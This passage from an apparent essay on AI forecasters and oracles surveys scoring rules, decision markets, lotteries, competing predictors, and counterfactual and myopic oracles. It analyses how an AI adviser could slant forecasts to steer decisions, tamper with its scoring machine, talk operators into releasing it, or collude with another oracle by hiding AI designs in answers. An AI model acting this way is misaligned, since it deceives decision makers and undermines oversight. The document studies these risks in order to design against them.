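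The reason is easy to see when a plan can only succeed or fail and the score depends only on the forecast for the chosen plan. Under a strictly proper score, one that makes the true belief the only best report, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the true chance of success. If the score treats success and failure symmetrically, an honest forecaster expects the same score at 20% as at 80%, and the lowest expected score is at 50%. A plan with a 50% chance of success therefore gives the forecaster a lower expected score than a plan with a 25% chance, though the decision maker prefers the 50% plan. By reporting 20% for the better plan and 25% for the other, the forecaster can get the decision maker to choose the worse plan. With the quadratic penalty, this reduces the forecaster's expected penalty from 0.25 to about 0.19. A logarithmic score changes the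 amounts but creates the same incentive.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that if the decision maker doesn't always take the best-looking option, the forecaster may gain by lying even about the plan that goes ahead. Suppose a board distrusts any forecast above 90%, its best plan has a 95% chance of success, and its only alternative has a 50% chance. If the adviser reports 95%, the board takes the alternative and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.25. If the adviser reports 90%, the board adopts the better plan and the expected penalty is 0.05. Boeken and colleagues prove that if people may react to forecasts in any way at all, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee honesty, apart from useless ones such as a fixed payment.

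A market of forecasters has a related problem. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on the result of each option and the organiser cancels all bets on the options it rejects. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two software developers. The market forecast is a 60% chance of finishing on time for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees with the figure for B but believes that A's should be 70%. The market pays for improvements to its forecasts, so the expert earns nothing if the manager hires B, whose forecast is already right. If the expert corrects A's figure and pushes B's below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for the correction. The expert therefore steers towards the option whose market forecast is wrong, whether or not that option is predictable.

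### Rewarding good results

Othman and Sandholm's theorem leaves a way out, because it covers only scores that treat success and failure alike. Suppose the city adds a bonus of 1 for success to the quadratic score. If the chosen plan has a chance p of success, an honest adviser expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This always rises with p. Tutoring is worth 0.64 to the adviser and the app 0.0025, so the adviser wants the city to choose tutoring and to receive an accurate forecast for it. Othman and Sandholm constructed a score with these two properties for plans that can only succeed or fail.

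Boeken and colleagues extend the idea to results of any kind. They reward the forecaster according to how good the result is for the decision maker, on a scale from 0 to 1, and add a small proper score for accuracy. The decision maker has to know that the expected results of any two plans differ by at least some amount Δ, and the accuracy score must never exceed Δ. Otherwise the forecaster might give up a slightly better plan for a more predictable one. When two plans are nearly equal, this leaves very little reward for an accurate forecast.

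Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, suggest asking for a recommendation instead of forecasts of the options. A company choosing between solar and wind power could ask one expert to recommend an investment and pay that expert a percentage of the profit. The expert then wants the more profitable investment, so the company can follow the recommendation. An outside stake can still bias the expert. If solar would earn $1 million more than wind and the expert's share is 5%, recommending wind costs the expert $50,000, but a commission from a wind company would outweigh that loss if it were larger than $50,000.

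The other difficulty is defining a good result. A city that pays for vaccinations may get more vaccinations but less of other health care. Hudson warns that the method can also fail if the result changes what the decision maker wants or her ability to report it. An adviser paid a bonus for success might favour a plan whose managers will report success whether or not the plan succeeds.

### Choosing at random

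Chen and colleagues found a way to make an expert honest about every option, including those the decision maker will probably reject. She chooses by lottery, giving each option some chance, and divides the expert's score by the chance that the lottery gave to the chosen option. If tutoring has a 95% chance of winning the lottery and the app 5%, the city multiplies the penalty for tutoring by 1/0.95 and the penalty for the app by 20. The expected total is

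0.95 × (penalty for tutoring / 0.95) + 0.05 × (penalty for the app / 0.05)

The lottery chances cancel, leaving the sum of the two penalties. The adviser can't reduce this sum by changing the odds, so it has no reason to steer towards the app. If it puts tutoring at 4% instead of 80%, its expected penalty rises by 0.76², or about 0.58, no matter how unlikely the city then is to choose tutoring.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that the assistant seldom marks, unless those questions count for proportionately more when they are marked. Chen and colleagues also prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen. If the decision maker never tried an option, two experts who disagreed only about that option would face the same expected scores, so no payment could make them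 give different answers about it.

To keep the expert honest, the city must sometimes take a plan it believes to be bad. With a 5% chance of funding the app, the overall chance of meeting the reading target falls from 80% to about 76%. The city could reduce the app's chance to 1%, but would then have to multiply the penalty for the app by 100. Chen and colleagues prove that the payment the organiser may have to make grows without limit as this chance approaches zero. Hudson points out that very small chances also make it harder to train an AI adviser, because the developer needs an enormous amount of data before the rare choices occur often enough for the model to learn from them.

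It is also doubtful that a city council would fund a reading app it expected to fail, even if a lottery had picked it. Experts who doubted that the council would follow the lottery would have no reason to be honest about the app. The council could more easily defend running the less promising plan in a few randomly selected districts, which would serve the same purpose if results there were a fair guide to results elsewhere.

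*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts the scheme for people who prefer to trade. It replaces the scores with contracts that pay out if a particular option wins the lottery and leads to a particular result. A contract on an option with a 5% chance of winning pays $20 instead of the usual $1.

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), the same two researchers remove the lottery. The decision maker withholds private evidence about one of the options, and the experts forecast what it shows. She can score their forecasts whatever she decides, so she is free to choose the best option. A city might keep the results of small trials of both plans secret and ask the adviser to predict them. But Wang and Pfeiffer assume that the decision maker's evidence is as informative as each expert's own and independent of it. If hand-picked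 tutors ran the trial, the adviser could predict its results honestly and still assume that novices would carry out the citywide plan, so scoring the prediction would not test that assumption.

### Competing predictors

Hudson uses two or more AI predictors instead of one. Each predictor forecasts the result of every option and receives its own score minus the average score of the others. The decision maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option whose forecast is best.

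Suppose both predictors put tutoring at 4%, so the city would choose the app. Their forecasts for the app are equally good, so both score zero. If one of them honestly reports 80% for tutoring, the city uses that forecast and funds tutoring. The honest predictor's expected penalty is 0.16 and the other's is about 0.74, so the honest one gains 0.58 and the other loses the same amount. An agreement to underrate tutoring is therefore unstable. A more predictable plan doesn't help either predictor, because it lowers both penalties equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

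Hudson proves that if the predictors all know the true chances and none can gain by changing its forecasts alone, the decision maker gets her preferred option and an accurate forecast for it. Forecasts for rejected options may still be wrong, though a rival could exploit a sufficiently bad one. The decision maker can also average the forecasts when there are two predictors, but with three or more this can fail because one honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the rest. Hudson shows that among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum score can work, so developers are unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

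Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted which of eight outcomes would follow from each of eight actions. A simulated user was more likely to choose actions with better predicted outcomes. Networks trained on accuracy alone became very accurate about the actions the user took, partly because they steered the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose early on but then fell sharply, and the user stopped getting better results. Networks trained against a rival forecast kept improving on both measures. In a second experiment, training against a slightly different forecast from the same network removed steering the network had already learned. This worked faster than ordinary training in which steering was no longer rewarded.

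These networks had no favourite action, and the simulation was very simple. Hudson's proofs also assume that every predictor has the same information. The experiment relaxed this a little by adding random variation to the forecasts, but two real advisers might disagree about a plan because one has read an evaluation that the other hasn't.

### An outside stake on top of the score

Boeken and colleagues describe another repair, which removes the preference for predictable plans without a lottery or a rival. An expected quadratic penalty has two parts:

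(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

Here p is the true chance and f the forecast. The term p(1 − p) is the unavoidable uncertainty that makes tutoring less attractive to the adviser than the app. If the decision maker can try the chosen plan several times, she can estimate this term and subtract it. If ten schools adopt tutoring and eight meet the target, her estimate of the remaining penalty is (0.8 − f)² − 0.16/9, where dividing by nine corrects for the small number of schools. An honest adviser's average penalty is then zero for any plan, so the adviser doesn't benefit from steering.

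An adviser whose penalty is zero for any plan has no reason to steer, but also no reason to resist an outside stake. The table shows how the adviser's expected score changes under each method if it puts tutoring at 4% and is honest about the app. Every method gives the quadratic penalty the same weight.

| Method | Change in expected score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary quadratic score | +0.11 |
| Unavoidable uncertainty subtracted | 0 |
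| Lottery | −0.58 |
| Scoring against an honest rival | −0.58 |
| Bonus of 1 for success | −0.64 |

All of these methods except Boutilier's assume that the adviser cares only about its score. An adviser that also wants the city to buy the app will tell the lie if it values that purchase more than the score it would lose, shown in the table. Under the quadratic score with uncertainty subtracted, even the slightest preference for the purchase is enough to make it lie.

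The protection is much weaker when the plans have similar chances of success. Suppose the adviser prefers a plan with a 70% chance of success to one with an 80% chance. With the lottery, it can report about 75% for both, just enough to reverse their order, and lose only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. With the success bonus, it loses 0.8² − 0.7² = 0.15 by getting the worse plan adopted. The penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the gap between the plans, while the loss of a bonus grows roughly in proportion to the gap. Close choices are also the easiest to reverse with a slanted report, so a share in the result protects them better than a score for accuracy does, provided that the city can define the result.

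Competition between predictors gives little protection if they have the same stake in the decision. Two copies of one model that both favour the 70% plan can each report 69% for the better plan, whose true figure is 80%. Either copy could raise its score by 0.11², or about 0.012, by reporting honestly, but it would then lose its preferred plan. Neither will be honest if that plan is worth more to it than the gain in score. Predictors with opposite preferences would expose each other's overly low forecasts, although each could still exaggerate the merits of its favourite.

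A city could combine the lottery with Boutilier's compensation. The lottery would penalize lying about the rejected plan, and the compensation would cancel the part of the adviser's stake that the city knows about. Any part the city doesn't know about would still lead the adviser to shade its answers somewhat. Another proposal is to score the adviser only on answers that nobody reads.

### Plans that leave details open

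Every method so far treats "tutoring" as a single option with one chance of success. That chance may not exist if, as in the insulation example, the forecast itself affects how people carry out the plan. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of many Covid cases that leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. If people always react in a way that makes the forecast wrong, no single forecast can be right, but it is still possible to forecast correctly how many cases there would be with distancing and how many without it.

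Boeken and colleagues prove that knowing what causes what guarantees a correct forecast only if the stated conditions block every route by which the forecast could affect the result. For tutoring, the city would have to specify the recruitment, the budget and anything else officials might change after reading the forecast. They admit that this requirement may be hard to justify in practice.

In a more everyday example from Hudson, a diner asks a predictor which restaurant to visit without saying what he would order. The predictor can then influence what he orders, and so how the meal turns out. For instance, it could forecast that he won't enjoy himself, which would lead him to order something cheap. Asking about each dish at each restaurant would prevent this. The same problem arises when a city names a plan but not its starting date.

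Two plans with ten yes-or-no details each have 2,048 versions between them. Hudson shows that the city could find the best version in eleven rounds by dividing them into two groups, using competing predictors to find which group contains the best one, and repeating with that group. The city could even do it in one round by first asking a predictor which version the city will end up choosing, then comparing that version with all the others.

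This works for details that the city controls, such as starting in September. But the city can't decide that forty qualified tutors will apply, so the adviser has to estimate the chance of that, and can slant the estimate.

### Scoring the assumptions

The city can score such an estimate like any other forecast, by asking the adviser for the chance that forty tutors apply and later counting the applicants. Suppose the true chance is 50% and the adviser reports 65%, roughly the weight that reversed the ranking of the vaccination plans. The adviser's expected quadratic penalty then rises by only 0.0225, from 0.25 to 0.2725. On any single occasion, the slant is as likely to lower the penalty as to raise it, since the penalty is 0.1225 if enough tutors apply and 0.4225 if they don't.

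Spreading the slant over more details reduces the penalty further. Suppose the adviser can raise its forecast by the desired amount by moving one weight by 30 percentage points, for a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09. If ten details matter equally, it can instead move each weight by 3 points, for a total penalty of 10 × 0.03² = 0.009. Asking the adviser to list more assumptions therefore gives reviewers more to inspect but reduces the total penalty for a slant of a given size.

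The adviser faces no penalty for its assumptions about a plan that the city rejects. If the city buys the app, for example, assuming a shortage of tutors carries no penalty unless the city uses a lottery or a trial to see what happens under both plans. Some implementation details, such as next year's state education budget, don't depend on the choice. The city can score forecasts of these whatever it decides, and they are the only implementation details to which Boutilier's results apply directly.

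Advisers often state an assumption without saying how likely it is, as in "if forty qualified tutors apply, the programme has a 90% chance of success." If only 25 apply, the city cannot score this forecast, just as Hanson's market cannot score a bet on an option that the organiser rejects. An adviser that expects 25 applicants can therefore give any figure it likes, and the council may remember the 90% but forget the condition.

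A vague condition is worse. If the adviser says that tutoring will work "with adequate staffing" and the programme fails, the adviser can argue that the staffing was inadequate and the forecast doesn't count, so only its successes go on its record. The city can prevent this by agreeing in advance how to measure the condition.

It can also require a forecast for each case and a chance for each case. The adviser might say that there is a 30% chance of forty applicants, and that the programme has a 90% chance of success with them and a 40% chance without. Together these imply an overall chance of

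0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%

The city can then score both the estimate for applicants and whichever of the two success forecasts turns out to apply. This works less well for unlikely cases. If there is only a 5% chance of forty applicants, exaggerating the success rate for that case by 30 points carries an expected penalty of 0.05 × 0.3² = 0.0045.

Chen and colleagues would solve this by dividing the penalty by the probability that the case occurs, which is possible because the decision maker sets the odds of her own lottery. But nobody sets the odds that forty tutors will apply, and if the city used the adviser's estimate of those odds, the adviser would have a new reason to misstate them. Boeken and colleagues note a similar problem with the lottery method when the decision maker has to estimate the probability of her own choice, since it is unclear whether she can do so without bias.

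## The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle proposed in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by steering a decision. Armstrong and O'Rourke were worried about an oracle clever enough to talk its operators into releasing it from the computer that confines it, which is a more dramatic danger than a poor vaccination plan. In both cases, the incentive arises because an oracle rewarded for answers that people read can increase its reward by changing what those people do.

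### Scoring only the unread answers

Suppose people ask the oracle to forecast a quantity F, such as a company's profit in three months, and it gives the answer o. On most occasions the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer. With some small probability there is instead an erasure event, E. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automated system waits for the profit figures and scores the oracle's accuracy. The reward is

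R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is the probability of an erasure event times the expected score within one. The oracle can't change that probability, so it does best by giving the answer that scores well when nobody reads it.

With a quadratic penalty, the oracle's expected loss in an erasure event is

E[(F − o)² | E] = (E(F | E) − o)² + Var(F | E)

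The last term is the spread of results, which created the incentive for the false forecast about tutoring. Here nobody reads the answer, so it can't affect the spread or the average result, E(F | E). Only the first term depends on the answer, and it is zero when o = E(F | E). The oracle therefore reports the result it expects if nobody reads its answer.

This argument assumes that the oracle cares only about R. If it also has a stake in the decision, rare erasure events strengthen its incentive to lie, because people act on most of its answers and only a few are penalized for inaccuracy. In Boutilier's example of the civic ceremony, the forecaster gained by lying if the hall was worth more than $10 to it. If the mayor scored one forecast in ten without reading it and read the other nine without scoring them, a stake of $1.12 would be enough. She could restore the $10 threshold by making the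 penalty nine times as large, but she would still need to know roughly how large the stake was.

### What simulated oracles learned

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6).

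The network learned only from erasure events. Its error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because it kept forecasting 6 for a company that then made 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true if published, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy in the ordinary way would have had an incentive to give it.

Armstrong later compared the design with three others in a simpler simulation. Each oracle gave a number between −5 and 5, and the average result depended on the number it published. Two numbers, −2 and 4, were self-fulfilling on average. He also included a cheat at 2.5, which represented an answer that gets a perfect score by tricking people or hacking the system. On 10% of turns, the simulation erased the counterfactual oracle's answer and published a zero instead.

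| Design | Answer it settled on | Average squared error once published |
|---|---|---|
| Averages past results and ignores its own influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Picks the most accurate of 11 permitted answers | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
| Picks the most accurate of 101 permitted answers | 2.5, the cheat | 0 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 1 | 2 |

The counterfactual oracle's answer of 1 was correct for the question it was set, since the average result was 1 when the simulation published a zero. It gained nothing by cheating, because the cheat works only when people read the answer. Armstrong's formulas imply that publishing a 1 raises the average result to 2, which explains the error in the last row. The two designs that chose answers to be accurate after publication were more accurate, although one of them achieved this by cheating.

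### Who carries out the plan when nobody reads the answer

A company makes a profit or a loss whether or not anyone reads a forecast, but a plan has no result until somebody carries it out. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work produces useful information only if, in an erasure event, people test the treatment and the scoring system receives the result.

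For a city, somebody therefore has to run the mobile clinics in erasure events, with particular nurses and a particular starting date, which settles the implementation details. This effect on implementation assumptions is an inference from the design. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't discuss it, and no known experiment has tested it on public programmes.

In the vaccination example, the clinics (plan A) average 40 thousand extra vaccinations and the pharmacies (plan B) average 46 thousand. Staffing moves either result by 6 thousand and timing by 4 thousand. The oracle has no stake, and its forecasts match the erasure trials it learns from (in thousands):

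| Who carries out the plans in erasure events | Plan A | Plan B | City chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff for both | 40 | 46 | B |
| Expert pilot teams, starting early, for both | 50 | 56 | B |
| Expert team and early start for A, ordinary staff for B | 50 | 46 | A |
| Cities that chose the plan without advice | 44.8 | 41.2 | A |

If expert pilot teams run both plans, the oracle learns to assume that both will be carried out well. Its forecasts are accurate for pilot teams and 10 thousand too high for the city's own staff, but B still comes out ahead. In the third row, a health department that favours mobile clinics has assigned its best people to the clinic trials and whoever was free to the pharmacy trials. The oracle's forecasts reflect those trials, and the city picks the worse plan. The bias now comes from the person who designs the trials rather than from the oracle.

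That person doesn't need to be so blatant. A comes out ahead if just over 65% of the clinic trials have good staffing and just over 65% start early, while the same shares of the pharmacy trials have poor staffing and start late. An adviser inventing its own probabilities needed the same 65%. But an auditor can use staff lists and starting dates to count how many clinic trials had experienced nurses or started early, and has no such records for an adviser's private estimate. The city could also assign crews and dates to the plans by lot, which would take the choice away from the department, although a pilot with three vans may still be a poor guide to a programme with sixty.

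The last row of the table shows what can happen without any trials. Suppose many cities use the oracle, and in an erasure event the officials see a blank screen, choose a plan themselves and carry it out. Cities that pick mobile clinics may be the ones that already employ outreach staff, so suppose 90% of them have good staffing. Cities that pick pharmacies may be short of staff, so suppose only 10% of them have good staffing. The oracle then forecasts 44.8 thousand for clinics and 41.2 thousand for pharmacies, and a typical city that trusts the comparison chooses wrongly, even though nobody has slanted the forecasts. This is the evidential reading of "what would happen if", in which adopting a plan is a sign of the resources behind it.

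Assigning plans to cities at random would remove this error but leave a smaller one. Officials who have read a forecast of 46 thousand may order enough vaccine for 46 thousand people. Officials who were assigned the same plan at random have no such figure, and may also feel less committed to a plan they didn't choose. The oracle therefore learns how people carry out a plan without advice, which may differ from how its readers will carry it out. Readers will still rank the two plans correctly unless reading the forecast helps A by at least 6 thousand more than it helps B.

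### Plans that nobody tries

If no city carries out the pharmacy plan in an erasure event, the oracle's forecast for that plan never receives a score. Hiding the answers therefore doesn't avoid Chen and colleagues' requirement that every option have some chance of being chosen.

Erasure events cause only a modest loss of vaccinations when there are just two plans to test. Suppose one question in ten leads to an erasure event, and the city then tosses a coin between the plans. Half of those times it picks the worse plan and carries out 6 thousand fewer vaccinations, an average loss of 300 per question. But if each plan has ten yes-or-no details, the two plans have 2,048 versions between them. If the city tried one version at random in each of a thousand erasure events, about 61% of the versions would remain untried. The oracle would have to extrapolate to these from the versions that were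 tried, so its answers about them would again depend on assumptions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar problem with the other design in their paper, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. If someone asks it which of several research projects to fund, the success of the funded project doesn't show whether another would have done better. They suggest also funding a project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. A city could compare plans this way in two districts, but people would know which plan the oracle had recommended and might give it more money or better staff.

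Medical statisticians have proposed something close to an erasure event for risk scores used on real patients. If a score warns doctors that a patient is in danger and they treat her successfully, her record shows a good outcome. Updating the score with that record makes it underestimate the risk to similar patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a holdout set, a group of patients whose care the score doesn't guide. A larger group makes the updated score more reliable but leaves more patients without its help, so the paper gives methods for choosing the group's size and demonstrates them on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy.

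Withholding a useful score from a patient needs a justification. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines the ethics of doing so. An oracle that advises on vaccination raises the same question, since residents of a city that draws an erasure event may get the worse programme. A holdout set also has its own implementation detail, which is the care doctors give without the score. The set measures patients' risk under that care, which may differ between hospitals.

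### Can the scoring system be trusted?

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design in machine learning terms. Each erasure event is a training example. The oracle gives its answer, the true result arrives from a source that the answer can't influence, and a simple program measures the distance between the two. Training never stops, so the oracle can adjust as the world changes, although it may perform badly until it does.

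The training examples are chosen at random, and the operators make the choice only after the oracle has answered. If the oracle can't predict which answers will count for training, it can't behave well only on those. This is an advantage over a test that the model can recognize as one, which can make it show less bias, as in the experiment on software upgrades. Wei Dai quotes Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who had described the same procedure under a different name.

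Alex Turner, who also works on AI safety, thought the design had only moved the difficulty to the scoring system, a physical machine that an oracle might tamper with to get its best score. The designers have to secure that machine against an oracle that may be far more capable than they are, and they have agreed not to look at the answers that would reveal an attack. Turner considered the idea worth pursuing but was not convinced that it removed the incentive to manipulate.

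Wei Dai had argued that tampering couldn't happen if only a program that computes a distance received the answer. He replied to Turner that the risk at least seemed much smaller than in a system where people look at the answer before producing the label. Another commenter added that training wouldn't reward tampering, so the main question was what kind of goal the trained model would end up with.

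This led Wei Dai to change his mind. He compared two models that training might produce. One tries to make its answer match the true result, and the other tries to make the scoring machine display a low error. As long as neither tampers with anything, they give identical answers, so training doesn't favour either one. He then realised that even the first model isn't safe, because it could reduce its error by changing the true result. The designers need a model that acts as if it had no influence over the result even when it does, which Wei Dai called a rather unnatural kind of agent. The model must also try to reduce its error on only one question at a time.

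The exchange concerned systems much more powerful than a city's adviser, but the point about identical answers also applies to slant. Suppose training produces a model that forecasts accurately but has a mild preference for mobile clinics. Erasure events penalize slant in its answers only if it is large enough to show up in the scores, and the preference itself can survive. A year of trials with ten erasure events could easily miss a shift of 3,200 vaccinations in each forecast, the amount that put A ahead of B at weights of 66%.

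### More than one oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased, as officials who find a blank screen may do. The first oracle can anticipate this, and will forecast what happens when people read the second oracle's answer. It therefore gives officials E(F | E₁), but they need E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected result when nobody reads either answer.

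The same thing can happen without anyone breaking the rules. A commenter on Wei Dai's post imagined several groups forecasting the same market, each with its own counterfactual oracle and its own random draws. When one oracle's answer goes unread, people still read the others' answers.

The company that makes 6 without a forecast shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are two oracles, each with an independent 10% chance of erasure, and investors react to a single visible forecast as they did in the experiment. When the first oracle's answer goes unread, investors see the second's nine times out of ten. If both oracles settle on the same forecast p, it has to satisfy

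p = 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × p)

which gives about 9.5. Both oracles would report 9.5 instead of 6, close to the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, and each would be answering its own question correctly. If the groups shared one random draw, so that all the answers disappeared together, the forecast would return to 6. But competing firms would have to agree to this. With three oracles drawing independently, all three answers would go unread together only once in a thousand questions.

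Someone suggested to Armstrong that the oracle could assume that neither its present answer nor any future one will be read, so that asking again would do no harm. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then describe a world in which the user keeps asking and never gets an answer. The user's frustration would influence every forecast.

He also found a stranger weakness, in which two counterfactual oracles could each hide in their answers the design of an AI that would reward the other. An oracle earns nothing when people read its message, so each would gain only from the other's. An oracle would do this only if it took its own choice as a sign of what similar oracles choose, which depends on how its developers build or train it.

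### Erasures that happen only in a model

The oracle in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) withholds no real answers, because erasure events happen only in its calculations. It uses two models of the world. The first, which it builds from observation, describes how people and events behave. The second, the planning world, is a copy of the first, except that people always see a blank screen where the answer would be. The oracle works out which answer would best predict events in the planning world and displays that answer in the real one.

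This removes the burden on patients and cities, but the learning system must then predict how people behave with a blank screen from records that contain none. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to some other question. An answer about school buses contains no advice on insulation, so the system can learn from a county board's later insulation decisions how the board acts without such advice. Holtman also repeats the warning about a second oracle, because people in the planning world might consult one whenever they see the blank screen.

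For questions about plans, Holtman's version loses the most useful part of the original, which is that real erasure events require somebody to carry out the plan. The result then corrects the oracle's assumptions about staffing and money. In the planning world, the oracle's own model determines which crews are available. If the county has never insulated houses on a large scale, no earlier record shows whether it would find experienced installers. The oracle has no incentive to slant this assumption to improve its score, but if training has already slanted the model, the procedure will not reveal it.

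*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar use of hypothetical questions, in which people ask an AI how likely an event would be if they deleted its answer immediately. The paper warns that if the hypothetical situation contradicts the system's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer may look valid. The data may also contain so little information about an untried plan that many answers look valid, even though the plan doesn't contradict the data.

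### What the reader actually wants to know

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the oracle's answer. People consult an oracle in order to act on its answer. Once they have read it, the assumption that nobody reads it is false, and if their reaction affects the result, the oracle has described a situation different from the one they are in.

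An alternative is to ask for a forecast that stays true after people read it, but several forecasts may meet that condition. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. A forecast of 10% comes true because it discourages everyone, and a forecast of 90% comes true because it encourages them. A forecast of 80% also comes true, though less stably. An oracle that picks one of these forecasts is choosing the company's chance of success, and an oracle with a stake in the outcome would pick the one it prefers.

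Heitzig's solution is to have the oracle report a set of values by a rule that leaves it no choice. In simple cases the set is an interval. One end is the result when the oracle gives no information. The other is the self-fulfilling forecast that people would reach by starting from that result and repeatedly asking what would happen if they published the latest figure. For the company with a profit of 6, the figures are 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5". This interval rule holds if a higher forecast never lowers the result and if the reaction to a range of values never falls outside the reactions to the single values in it.

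*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same difficulty by treating a published forecast as set from outside. The predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible figure. Separate code, which auditors can inspect, then chooses among the figures that would come true if published. Heitzig offers his rule as one way for that code to choose.

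Both approaches depend on estimates of how people would react to unpublished forecasts. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because only the forecast that the oracle actually gave can be checked against what happens. The rule also does not constrain assumptions about how a plan is carried out. If an adviser assumes that experienced nurses will staff the clinics, both ends of the interval will rise.

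### Comparing read and unread predictions

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) reworks the counterfactual oracle as a program that predicts the next item in a series of observations. After each erasure, a marker is added to the program's record. The operator gets a counterfactual forecast by asking what comes next if the marker will appear. The operator can also ask without that assumption, and the difference between the two forecasts shows how far the oracle could be manipulating events through its prediction. The forecasts would be 6 and 10.5 for the company, and the same as each other for an eclipse.

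A large gap isn't proof of bad intentions. A forecast that the clinics will run short of nurses may lead the city to hire more, as a good warning should. Holtman similarly argues that, with risks, people want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them.

A small gap also doesn't show that the adviser is free of slant. If it assumes good staffing and an early start for the clinics in both forecasts, it will report 50 thousand whether or not its answer is read. The gap is then zero, but the forecast is 10 thousand too high. Armstrong's comparison detects the answer's influence on events. It misses the slanted assumption, which cancels out because it is in both forecasts.

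The operator can learn more by comparing forecasts with results. In the vaccination example, results for the clinics have a standard deviation of about 7.2 thousand. Comparing ten cities that ran the clinics without reading a forecast with ninety that read one would be enough to detect an influence of 5 thousand vaccinations at two standard errors. The operator can also use the ten unread trials to test the assumptions. If those ten cities averaged 40 thousand vaccinations, a forecast of 50 thousand would be too high by more than four standard errors, provided that ordinary staff had run the clinics.

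## Myopic oracles and other predictors built to ignore consequences

Erasure events cost a city money and sometimes leave it with the worse plan. A developer could avoid them by building an oracle that ignores what its answers lead to. A myopic oracle is a partial solution, because it optimizes only its score on the current question.

Let a be the answer that the oracle is about to give, S₁ its score on that answer, and S₂, S₃ and so on its scores on later questions. Myopic and far-sighted oracles choose a to maximise different quantities:

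myopic: E[S₁ | a]

far-sighted: E[S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … | a]

Here E[… | a] is the average the oracle expects if it gives answer a. The two oracles behave alike as long as the answer doesn't affect later questions.

Take the adviser that puts the chance of enough tutors applying at 65% instead of 50%, at an expected cost of 0.0225, and suppose that this tips the city towards tutoring. Once the city adopts it, the city will ask ten more questions, each with an expected penalty 0.01 lower than if it had bought the reading app. That is a small difference, the amount an honest forecaster saves when an event's chance is 60% rather than 50%. The slant changes the far-sighted adviser's expected total by

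−0.0225 + 10 × 0.01 = +0.0775

so the far-sighted adviser slants. The myopic adviser counts only the −0.0225 and stays honest.

Three later questions would be enough for the adviser to gain more from the slant than it loses. Even if it valued each question at only 70% of the one before, its total gain from the ten would be 0.0227, slightly more than the loss. A developer who shortens an oracle's horizon without limiting it to the current question may therefore leave the motive in place.

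Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, that a far-sighted oracle's incentives also depend on how its developer scores it. An oracle that earns points for accuracy benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that only receives penalties benefits when people stop asking. Under the quadratic penalty, each unasked question with 50–50 odds spares it a penalty of 0.25, about eleven times what the slant above adds. Such an adviser might favour a plan that the city can't revise, because a settled plan raises fewer questions.

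### What an oracle might ignore

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explored the worry that a machine rewarded for accuracy might learn to make its forecasts come true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considered how to get useful forecasts from language models without the models doing this. Rubi and Johannes, whom Hubinger mentored, wrote their post after the first and before the second.

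Wei Dai noticed that systems with different aims can give identical answers in training. If the training data are historical records, an oracle that ignores the consequences of its answers and one that would exploit them differ only once people start to act on the answers.

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its answer and the world when it chooses the answer. A counterfactual oracle forecasts an imagined world in which its answer has no influence, but it can still choose that answer for its effect on the real world. Rubi and Johannes compare this to someone whose friends ask whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. He knows that the fight is fictional, but he may say whatever will impress them. Similarly, an adviser could forecast what mobile clinics would achieve if nobody read its report, then skew the figure to influence the city,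 which will read it.

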